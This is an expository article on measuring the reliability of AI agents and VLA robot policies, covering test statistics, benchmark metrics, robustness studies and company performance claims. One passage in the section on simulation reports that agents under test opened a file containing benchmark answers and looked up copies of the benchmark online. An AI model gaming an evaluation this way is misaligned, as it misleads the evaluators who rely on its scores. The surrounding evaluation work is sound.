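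Suppose the model in the solvent experiment sets the heater to 180 °C instead of 80 °C. A chemist would probably notice and correct the error in a written plan, but if the model controls the heater directly, the solvent could boil over and catch fire. A separate thermostat that cuts the heater's power at 100 °C prevents this, whatever temperature the model sets. Because the thermostat is a safety function, the failure limits in IEC 61508 are suitable for judging it.

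The model's error rate still matters because it determines how often the thermostat has to act. If the laboratory runs 50 heating steps a day on 250 days a year, and the model chooses an unsafe temperature once in 1,000 steps, the thermostat must act about 12.5 times a year, so the hourly limits in IEC 61508 apply to it. For the thermostat to stay in the class that acts no more than once a year, the model could make this error at most once in 12,500 steps.

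Switching off the power is not always safe in chemistry. A reaction that gives off heat continues after the heater stops, and it may get hotter if the same switch stops the cooling pump. The laboratory has to work out a safe state for each procedure, such as one with the reagent valve closed and the cooling still running. Chemical plants face the same problem on a larger scale and have their own functional safety standard, IEC 61511.

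A thermostat also can't detect a dangerous mixture. Bleach and acid, both common, release chlorine gas when mixed. Control software can block listed combinations, but the list covers only known hazards, and the software can miss even those if a bottle is mislabelled. Capping volumes and using a fume hood limit the harm from unlisted reactions. The laboratory can also require a chemist to approve each new procedure before its first run.

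These limits do not cover errors that are physically harmless but spoil the measurement. Some of these errors cannot be undone, such as a wrong command that uses up a patient's only biopsy. A step that consumes an irreplaceable sample therefore needs a stricter limit than the same step on a solvent that the laboratory can buy again.

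## How to measure reliability and how many trials it takes

A requirement such as 99.95% is useful only if someone can check whether the system meets it. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition assumes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and that none of these is yet well defined for AI agents. Anyone who tests an agent therefore has to define all three before the first trial.

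### The procedure

A test of the robot that puts cups in the sink could go as follows:

1. State the operating conditions and what counts as a failure. The conditions might be one kitchen and every cup the family owns. A failure might be any attempt that breaks something or leaves the cup outside the sink after two minutes.
2. Draw the test tasks in the proportions in which they occur in use.
3. Run each task several times from the same starting point.
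4. Change the lighting, the wording of the instruction and other conditions within the stated range, and run the tasks again.
5. Record how confident the system was in each result and how much harm each failure did.
6. Report every rate with an interval that shows how far chance alone could have moved it.

The mix of tasks can change the result more than a year of improvements to the robot. Suppose the robot succeeds with 99% of mugs, 95% of glasses and 70% of espresso cups. Its success rate in a household is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by that cup's share of use:

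mostly mugs (80%, 15%, 5%): 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70 ≈ 97%

mostly espresso (30%, 10%, 60%): 0.30 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 81%

Software engineers call such a mix of demands an *operational profile*. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) build it into a method for language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They argue that benchmarks, which exist mainly to rank models on fixed sets of tasks, can't support claims about reliability when users' tasks differ from the benchmark's. A laboratory could base its profile on the requests its chemists made last year. The test would then include very few of the rare but dangerous tasks, so the laboratory should test these more often than they occur and weight the average by how often each task actually occurs.

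Intervals matter because many published rates come from short tests. Xiaomi's 90.2% figure came from a three-hour run, which is enough time for about 142 cycles of 76 seconds each. If the cycles were independent, the 95% interval is about 84% to 94%.

Repeating a task does not narrow the interval as much as adding a new task, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The number of independent trials that a test is worth is approximately:

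effective trials = T × K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here T is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, and r is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 26 tasks and five runs each, the test is worth 130 independent trials if r is 0, but only 26 if r is 1. At a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second. A tester who wants a precise average should therefore add tasks, but still needs repeated runs to find out whether the system does the same thing twice.

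### Two agents with the same average

Suppose that two research agents both have an average success rate of 90%. Agent A has a 90% chance on every task. Agent B always solves nine-tenths of the tasks and never solves the rest. Two measures tell them apart. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p and independent runs, they are:

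pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester computes them for each task and averages over the tasks:

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agent A is better for writing a program that must pass automatic tests, because the user can run it eight times and keep a version that works. Agent B is better for a job that must go right every day without a check, for the same reason as the robot that drops only glass cups. A developer who publishes only pass@k is reporting capability, and the figure rises with every extra run even if the agent stays the same.

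Estimating pass^k takes at least k runs per task. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, squaring its success rate gives 0.64 for pass^2, but this method overestimates on average. A better estimate is the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which is 6 out of 10, or 0.60.

### Twelve metrics for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues (ICML 2026) have made the broadest attempt so far to measure the reliability of agents. They measure their four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

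| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs' proportions of action types |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of actions that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation / mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
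| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tools / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
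| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation in each task that had one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety is calculated separately as 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm), so it falls as violations become more frequent or more severe.

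The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customers who want an airline to change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 verified ones.

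Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the testers turned off random sampling, so that the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the data centre's arithmetic. They also had GPT-4o reword each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and they changed date formats and field names in the data. For the fault test, their software introduced timeouts, server errors and similar problems into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the records and judged whether there were violations and how severe they were.

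*Consistency* was low. The final scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* put outcome consistency between 0.55 and 0.87. The agents were better at repeating the mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than their order (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. An agent can also score well on consistency by failing regularly. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other agents.

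*Robustness* scores were mostly close to 1 for faults and changed data formats, but ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 when the instructions were reworded. The fault scores are weaker evidence than they appear because, in the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a disturbed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then reach the agent as failures.

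*Predictability* improved in that newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, stated confidence closer to their actual success rate. But discrimination, which means giving failures lower confidence than successes, improved only on τ-bench and stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for deciding which results to discard. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

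*Safety* also improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. That may be too mild, since ten of the 15 agents have harm scores of 0.50 or less on the tracker, which means the tasks where they broke rules averaged at least medium severity.

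Overall reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months of releases. The agent with the highest overall reliability score, 0.87, ranked fourth in accuracy. The score is an index, not a probability.

Rabanser and colleagues note several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each, so other tasks or tools could give different profiles. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics and the equal weights are partly subjective. They also turned off random sampling, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Neither benchmark involves a robot or a laboratory, so a roboticist could use the same method but would need to measure new scores.

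Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. An agent that succeeds on every task with a probability of exactly one half should score 0 for outcome consistency. With five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because some tasks will by chance give the same result four or five times. An earlier version of the metric wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, used that version to report outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The corrected scores replace those figures.

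### How errors build up over a long task

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 70-step task only about half the time:

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.85% of its steps right. Errors add up faster in systems that decide many times a second. A VLA model that outputs a new run of movements every half second produces 7,200 runs an hour. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the chance of a dangerous movement in an hour is about 0.7%, roughly 7,000 times the limit of one in a million hours.

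Independence is a strong assumption. If the average step in a 70-step task succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task can succeed anywhere from 30% to 99% of the time, depending on how the errors are spread across attempts. If a dirty camera spoils all 70 steps in one attempt out of 100 and nothing goes wrong in the other 99, the task succeeds 99% of the time. If no attempt ever contains more than one error, the errors spoil as many attempts as possible, and only 30% succeed (1 − 70 × 0.01).

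Recovery from errors matters as much. If the agent corrects half of its errors, the uncorrected error rate falls to 0.5% per step and the success rate for 70 steps rises to about 70%. If it corrects nine in ten, the success rate is 93%. But errors can also become more frequent as a task goes on. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones became unstable. Testers should therefore run whole tasks from start to finish, and use single-step success rates mainly to find where failures begin.

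METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the effect of length directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times in five, and it is always shorter. A simple calculation shows how quickly the length shrinks. If a model fails at a constant rate per minute of task, its horizon at a success rate q is:

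horizon at q = 50% horizon × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

METR fits a curve to each model's results instead of assuming a constant rate, so its two horizons can be further apart than in this example. Either way, a model reported to handle 12-hour tasks fails half the time on tasks of that length, and someone who needs 99% reliability has to give it much shorter tasks.

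### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a robot completes n trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero, because a robot with a small failure rate can get through n trials by luck. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

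For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

A hundred perfect trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Turned round, the rule gives the length of the test:

| Requirement | Failure-free test needed |
|---|---|
| 99% success | 300 trials |
| 99.9% success | 3,000 trials |
| 99.95% success | 6,000 trials |
| 99.999% success | 300,000 trials |
| At most one dangerous failure in a million hours | 3 million hours |

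Proving the 99.95% reliability from the nut-fitting example would take 6,000 cycles, or about 127 hours of work, which is a reasonable acceptance test for a factory. In high-stakes settings where agents work alone, Rabanser and colleagues think unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Proving the upper end of that range takes a hundred times as many trials as proving the lower end.

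A system can still pass after a failure, but the test has to be longer. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. The tester has to choose the length of the test and the permitted number of failures in advance, because stopping when the results happen to look good can make a poor system seem reliable.

The rule is also hard for manufacturers to satisfy. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot needs a true failure rate of no more than about 1 in 28,000.

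One robot working day and night would need 342 years to accumulate three million hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days. A large company could run such a fleet, but doing so would expose people to the robots before anyone knows they are safe enough. The fleet's hours count only if all the robots run the same version in the conditions that matter. For example, we would learn little about how a robot behaves near a toddler from a million hours of it working alone in a fenced cell.

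*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), written at NASA, does a similar calculation for aircraft. If a computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

### What earlier evidence can add

If testing alone takes too long, the manufacturer might combine it with other reasons for trusting the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much this can help. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate, called the *prior*, and updates it with the test results. For an assessor who starts out knowing nothing, the result after t₀ hours without failure is:

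chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free. Reaching the same confidence for a billion hours takes a billion failure-free hours of testing.

A prior belief can raise the figure. In the simplest version of their general formula, the prior works like b failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the system before the test:

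chance of no failure in the next t hours = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

To reach an even bet on a million hours after a test of 1,000 hours, the assessor has to start with b = 999,000. The test has then contributed a thousandth of the confidence, and the prior the rest. Littlewood and Strigini do not object to strong priors as such, but they insist that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation. They examine the usual candidates:

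- The developer's earlier products all met the requirement. After n successes in n projects, and with no other knowledge, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten good products give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that this one falls short.
- The developer has found and fixed many faults. The most frequent faults show up early, so later fixes help less and take longer to find. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times as long. A fix can also introduce a new fault.
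- Several versions check each other. Butler and Finelli calculate that three programs, each of which fails once in a million runs, would outvote almost every error if they failed independently. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Experiments found that separately written programs fail together more often than independence implies, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer.
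- A mathematical proof shows that the design is correct. The proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that several kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one alone, but that the gain is far smaller than the most critical systems require. They wrote about hand-coded software, but their argument seems at least as strong for a VLA model, because retraining it to fix one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere and nobody has a formal description of an environment like a cluttered kitchen.

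For moderate requirements, Bayesian methods are more useful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define the reliability of a language model as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 95 of 100 tasks, and the laboratory wants to know how likely it is to succeed in all of the next ten. Simple multiplication gives 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A Bayesian estimate that initially treats every success rate as equally likely gives 56%, because it allows for a true rate below 95%.

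The same method can show how much an answer depends on the prior. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks without failure, and three assessors estimate the chance that it will complete the next 100 without failure. An assessor who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gets 50%. An optimist who also credits the agent with 100 earlier successes gets 67%. A sceptic who instead adds one imaginary failure gets 25%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range when the assessors can't justify a single prior. Their method can also combine evidence from related kinds of task, so that results on Python programs can inform an estimate for C++ programs when there are few C++ tests.

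Their calculation assumes that each task is unaffected by earlier ones. This assumption fails if an agent keeps a memory or works on the results of earlier tasks, because one mistake can affect everything that follows. The usual remedy in industrial software is to treat a whole session as one trial. For the solvent experiment, one trial would be the entire project, from search to report, so 300 failure-free trials would mean 300 projects without a failure.

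Simulation can supply trials much faster than real work can. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible since their first paper, and say they never set a fixed numerical limit. But as the number of trials grows, they argue, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment works properly and evaluates the results correctly. Rabanser and colleagues had this problem in their own tests. According to Princeton, their agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers, and some agents went to websites that had copies of the benchmark. More runs would not have revealed the leak, because an agent that looks up the answer succeeds every time. The testers closed these routes before computing the final scores.

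## How robots perform outside the benchmark

Simulation is the easiest way to test how a robot policy performs when conditions get worse, because a tester can replay the same scene with a single change. Developers of VLA models often report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm, for example, puts a bowl in a drawer or a moka pot on a stove. Several models succeed in more than nine attempts out of ten. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced disturbances into 40 of these tasks.

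### Seven models under 22 disturbances

Chen and colleagues tested seven models by disturbing five things: the camera image, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own joint and gripper positions, the movement commands, and the objects in the scene. They defined 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, and applied them one at a time without changing the goal or the success check. Each model attempted every task from five starting points under every setting. This made 13,200 disturbed rollouts per model, plus 200 clean ones for comparison, or 93,800 rollouts in total.

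| Model | Clean success | Disturbed success | Share of clean success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

The success rates under disturbance don't predict how often a robot would succeed in a real workplace. They weight all 22 disturbances equally, although a factory may have dim light every evening and a dropped command once a year. Some disturbances are also more severe than their names suggest. The strongest version of the ambiguous instruction removes most of the words that tell one object from another, but the test still counts only the original object as correct. A person asked to put "the mug" on "the plate" in a scene with two of each would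 often fail too, unless she could ask which ones were meant. The strongest sensor test sets every position reading to zero, a fault that a real robot should detect and stop for.

The results are more useful for finding weak points. Five of the most damaging disturbances were:

| Disturbance | Mild to strong setting | Average share of clean success kept | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks part of the camera's view | 10% to 40% of the image | 32.7% | 23% to 44% |
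| Error in the reported gripper position | typically 1 to 5 cm, with 5° to 15° of rotation | 39.1% | 29% to 51% |
| Motion blur | 5 to 15 pixels | 45.9% | 2% to 69% |
| Delayed movement commands | 1 to 5 steps | 47.7% | 42% to 59% |
| Distracting clauses added to the instruction | 1 to 3 clauses | 48.5% | 0.4% to 72% |

Every model performed much worse when something blocked the view or commands arrived late, so switching models would not solve those problems. Extra objects on the table did much less harm, and models kept an average of 78% of the success rate they had in clean conditions. Dropped commands did less harm than late ones for every model.

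Some models barely cope with blur and distracting instructions, while others do fairly well. When testers added a single distracting clause to an otherwise unchanged instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5% of its success rate in the clean test and AVA-VLA kept 1.6%, while the other five models kept about 60% to 73%. In a kitchen, such a clause might be a remark about dinner in the same sentence as the request. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% in the clean test, so a buyer who saw only that score would have no reason to prefer either.

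Even the disturbed average can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that a camera on a fast-moving arm delivers strongly blurred images in one attempt out of ten and clear ones otherwise. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, leads both success columns in the first table, but strong motion blur leaves it only 0.5% of its clean success. TBD-VLA keeps about 68%. Their expected success rates on this job are:

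π0.5: 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 0.5% ≈ 87%

TBD-VLA: 0.9 × 95.5% + 0.1 × 65% ≈ 92%

The second-place model is therefore better for this job. Chen and colleagues make the same point about communication delays and recommend that developers report each disturbance separately.

The test uses only one simulated arm. It gives every model the same maximum of 220 steps and the same number of movements per decision, which may suit some models poorly. It also applies only one disturbance at a time, whereas a real kitchen can be dim, cluttered and noisy at once.

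### New tasks and combined disturbances

LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, two earlier extensions of LIBERO, also vary factors such as the layout, camera angle and wording. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-GAUGE* that most such benchmarks change only one factor at a time, and they built a test that combines them. Across 12 models, the average robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the number of disturbance categories rose from one to three. The score is an index, not a success rate. The fall shows why a robot that passes separate lighting and camera tests still needs a test that changes both at once.

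The same benchmark tests models on tasks they were not specifically trained for. The models averaged 22.3% overall, with 32.9% on tasks within the familiar range and 7.2% on tasks outside it. Nine of the 12 models scored zero on unfamiliar tasks that required them to combine abilities. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% overall and came second to last. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so these scores are not directly comparable, but they show that a model can be nearly perfect on LIBERO without being good at related tasks.

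Training can fix some of these weaknesses if the developer knows what they are. Xiao and colleagues used their results to choose new training examples for π0.5 and tested it on scenes they had held back. Its score without task-specific training rose by 72.4 points, and its robustness to one combination of disturbances rose by 31.8 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which vary one factor at a time, raised robustness by only 10.9 points, although it used a larger number of successful examples. A factory that knows its robot will meet glare and vibration together could therefore train for that pair, but it could not prepare the robot in the same way for a combination that no one has thought of.

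### Two studies on physical arms

A physical arm has loose joints, imperfect motors and a camera that may be out of position. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) used the SO-101, a cheap, open-source tabletop arm on which these problems are severe. They steered it through each of four tasks 100 times and used the recordings to train three VLA models and ACT, a policy that learns by imitation without language training. They then ran each policy 20 times on each task, for 320 trials in all.

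| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56% |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51% |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 33% |

Wall-X moved the pen in 19 of 20 trials but never completed the sorting task, which was to put the pink block on a plate and remove the others. A demonstration video of either task would mislead viewers about its performance on the other. The differences between tasks are far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between policies may be. Nineteen successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%, and ACT beat SmolVLA by only one trial out of 80.

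Yu and Qiu also recorded how the policies failed. In more than 90% of each policy's failed trials, the arm had an unstable grip or none, and about as often it repeated a movement without making progress. In 46% of π0.5's failed trials and 98% of ACT's, there was also a *state mismatch*, meaning that the policy continued as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving as if it held a pen that it had never picked up. The paper says that each failure received a single main type, but the shares add up to well over 100%, so the graders must have marked several types per trial. The figures therefore don't show which problem came first.

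The policies seldom recovered once something had gone wrong. π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 such events (31%), Wall-X from 21%, ACT from 6% and SmolVLA from 3%. On the packing task, π0.5 recovered six times and succeeded in 11 trials, so perhaps half of those successes depended on recovery. All four recovery rates are far below the 90% assumed in the earlier calculation for a nut-fitting station, where a first-attempt success rate of 99.5% was enough.

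The study can't separate the model's weaknesses from the arm's. A more precise arm would probably grip better, and the same policies might then score much higher. This matters less to a buyer than to a researcher, since the buyer gets the model and the arm together.

A better arm doesn't guarantee a working system either. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) tried to get two open models, OpenVLA and its successor OpenVLA-OFT, to work on a UR5e, an industrial arm designed to work near people. Both models are older than the best current ones, and the study describes the arm's behaviour without giving success rates. It is useful because it compares what the developers saw on their screens with what the robot did.

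The first test used recordings of another UR5 robot that had been part of OpenVLA's training data. At each step, the model received the recorded image and predicted the next movement. The predicted path had roughly the right shape, but its movements were about 30% to 40% too small. When the model controlled the real arm from live images, the arm moved in one direction for a while and then more or less stopped. Moving the objects on the table did not visibly change its path.

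Hochedel and Lalonde then trained OpenVLA on their own recordings. The training error soon dropped to zero and the reported accuracy reached 100%. They got similar curves when they replaced the camera images with black ones. A model that scores perfectly on black images has probably memorised typical movements, and this couldn't be detected from the accuracy figure alone. OpenVLA's developers left a validation step out of their training program because, according to them, validation accuracy doesn't reliably predict success at the task.

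OpenVLA-OFT did better. Its individual predictions were smooth and sensible, but its path drifted steadily further from the correct one when each prediction built on the last. A test on recordings doesn't detect this drift, because it puts the model back on the correct path before every step. Suppose a policy is one millimetre off at each step, always in the same direction. The test on recordings would show an error of one millimetre, but after 60 steps the gripper would be six centimetres from where it should be, enough to miss a cup.

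Tests on recordings are still worth running, because a model that fails them is unlikely to work on the robot. But they can't replace trials in which the policy's errors affect what it has to do next. A simpler imitation policy trained on the same data followed the correct path more steadily than either VLA model, so a larger model is not necessarily the safer choice for a single fixed task.

### Long runs on chosen tasks

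Companies report much better figures than these. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model that first learned from half a million hours of data, mostly from people wearing sensors as they worked, and then needed only about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a version trained on the task alone. These averages match the three tasks for which it published separate results:

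| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | Trained on the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |

The differences are so large that the broad early training very likely helped. But all three models are Generalist's own, so the table doesn't show how GEN-1 compares with a competitor's model. Generalist also doesn't say how many trials each 99% is based on.

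It does give the length of several runs "without intervention". If every item in a run was a success, the rule from the previous section (3 divided by the number of trials) gives the highest failure rate that the run leaves open:

| Run | Items | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding shirts | 86 | 3.5% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing vacuum cleaners | 200 | 1.5% |
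| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |

The run of 86 shirts is therefore compatible with a robot that spoils one shirt in 29. The block-packing run is much stronger evidence, but it is still shorter than the 6,000 trials needed to demonstrate 99.95% reliability.

The true rates could be worse than the table suggests for two reasons. First, a run without intervention may still include failures, since a robot that folds a box badly and moves on to the next one needs no help. Second, Generalist may have reported only its better runs. If GEN-1's success rate were exactly 99%, it would have a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes without a failure, the same chance for the vacuum cleaners, and a 37% chance for 100 phones. The chance of achieving all three at the first attempt would be below 1%. Either the true rates are higher than 99%, which is possible because Generalist sometimes writes "99%+", or the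 runs contained some failed items, or the company picked good runs from a larger number.

Publishing only the best runs can make a mediocre robot look excellent. A robot that fails at one shirt in 20 will, on average, handle 86 in a row without a failure about once every 1,600 shirts, so a tester who films everything can eventually publish a video of a perfect streak. The bound in the table is valid only if the tester reported every run.

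The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Generalist says that some of the tasks it tried don't reach 99% and that some jobs would need an even higher rate, but it doesn't say how many tasks it tried. The average therefore describes tasks on which GEN-1 does well. A buyer can't assume that GEN-1 will do as well on a different task, though finding out takes only an hour of robot data.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

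GEN-1 learned each task on the robot that would perform it. In a test published on 17 September 2026, Figure took a humanoid robot running its Helix 2.5 model to 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the strict rules Figure used to score its humanoid robot on household tasks. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, spending at most a minute on each. A towel counted as folded only if its four corners lay within an inch of each other. A bed counted as made only if the pillows and both corners of the duvet were in the top third and the fabric was smooth. There was no partial credit,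 and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure fixed the scoring rules before the test, used the same version of the model for each task in every home, and checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for these tasks. The graders did not know which model they were scoring, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure had already trained Helix 2.5 on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. The result doesn't show whether the robot can do a chore it has never learned, such as emptying a bin.

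For comparison, Figure trained a second model on the same task data but without Index, its large collection of recordings of human behaviour. That model succeeded in about 9% of trials. As with GEN-1, broad early training made a large difference. According to 凤凰网, Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate that its predecessor, Helix 02, had reached at a single site where Figure had collected data, and it needed only half as much data to adapt to the tasks. This is progress in operating in new places. But if Figure scored both models the same way, Helix 02 succeeded only about half the time at that site.

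Part of the gap between the 56% and GEN-1's 99% arises because Generalist counts individual boxes and phones, whereas Figure counts whole chores. A robot that handles each toy correctly 99% of the time would clear a room of 14 toys in only 87% of attempts (0.99¹⁴), and one that clears it 56% of the time may be handling about 96% of the toys correctly. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the harder conditions, though the tasks differ too much to calculate the size of that effect.

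The trials probably weren't independent, because a low bed or a dark room affects every trial in the same home. Independent trials would give the 56% a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 14 trials per home and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 420 trials give about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 7 points. That is still precise enough to show that the robot is far from dependable. A household that gave it three such chores a day would find more than one unfinished on an average day.

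In an overall rate, a room with one toy left under the sofa and a trial that someone had to stop because the robot was about to hurt somebody both count as failures, so a household can't tell from the rate which kind to expect. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and have not been through independent peer review. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

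Figure's competitor 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that will arrive with what the company calls basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This may well get more chores done, but a success rate for the service would measure the robot and the expert together.

### One task at BMW

An earlier Figure robot, Figure 02, had a much narrower job. In 2025, it spent ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, picking up sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. Market Business News reports that it handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or roughly one part every 50 seconds.

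The robot's months of work at a real plant are stronger evidence of endurance than any of the videos. But the totals measure how much work it did, not how often it failed. The count of 90,000 parts moved would be the same whether about 900 had gone wrong (a 99% success rate) or about 90 (99.9%), a difference a plant manager would notice.

The 1,250 hours are also too few to show that the robot is safe to stand next to. Even if it made no dangerous movements in that time, the true rate could still be about one every 417 hours, while the limit for performance level d is one in a million hours. BMW added safety barriers and partitions, which protect workers even if the robot moves dangerously.

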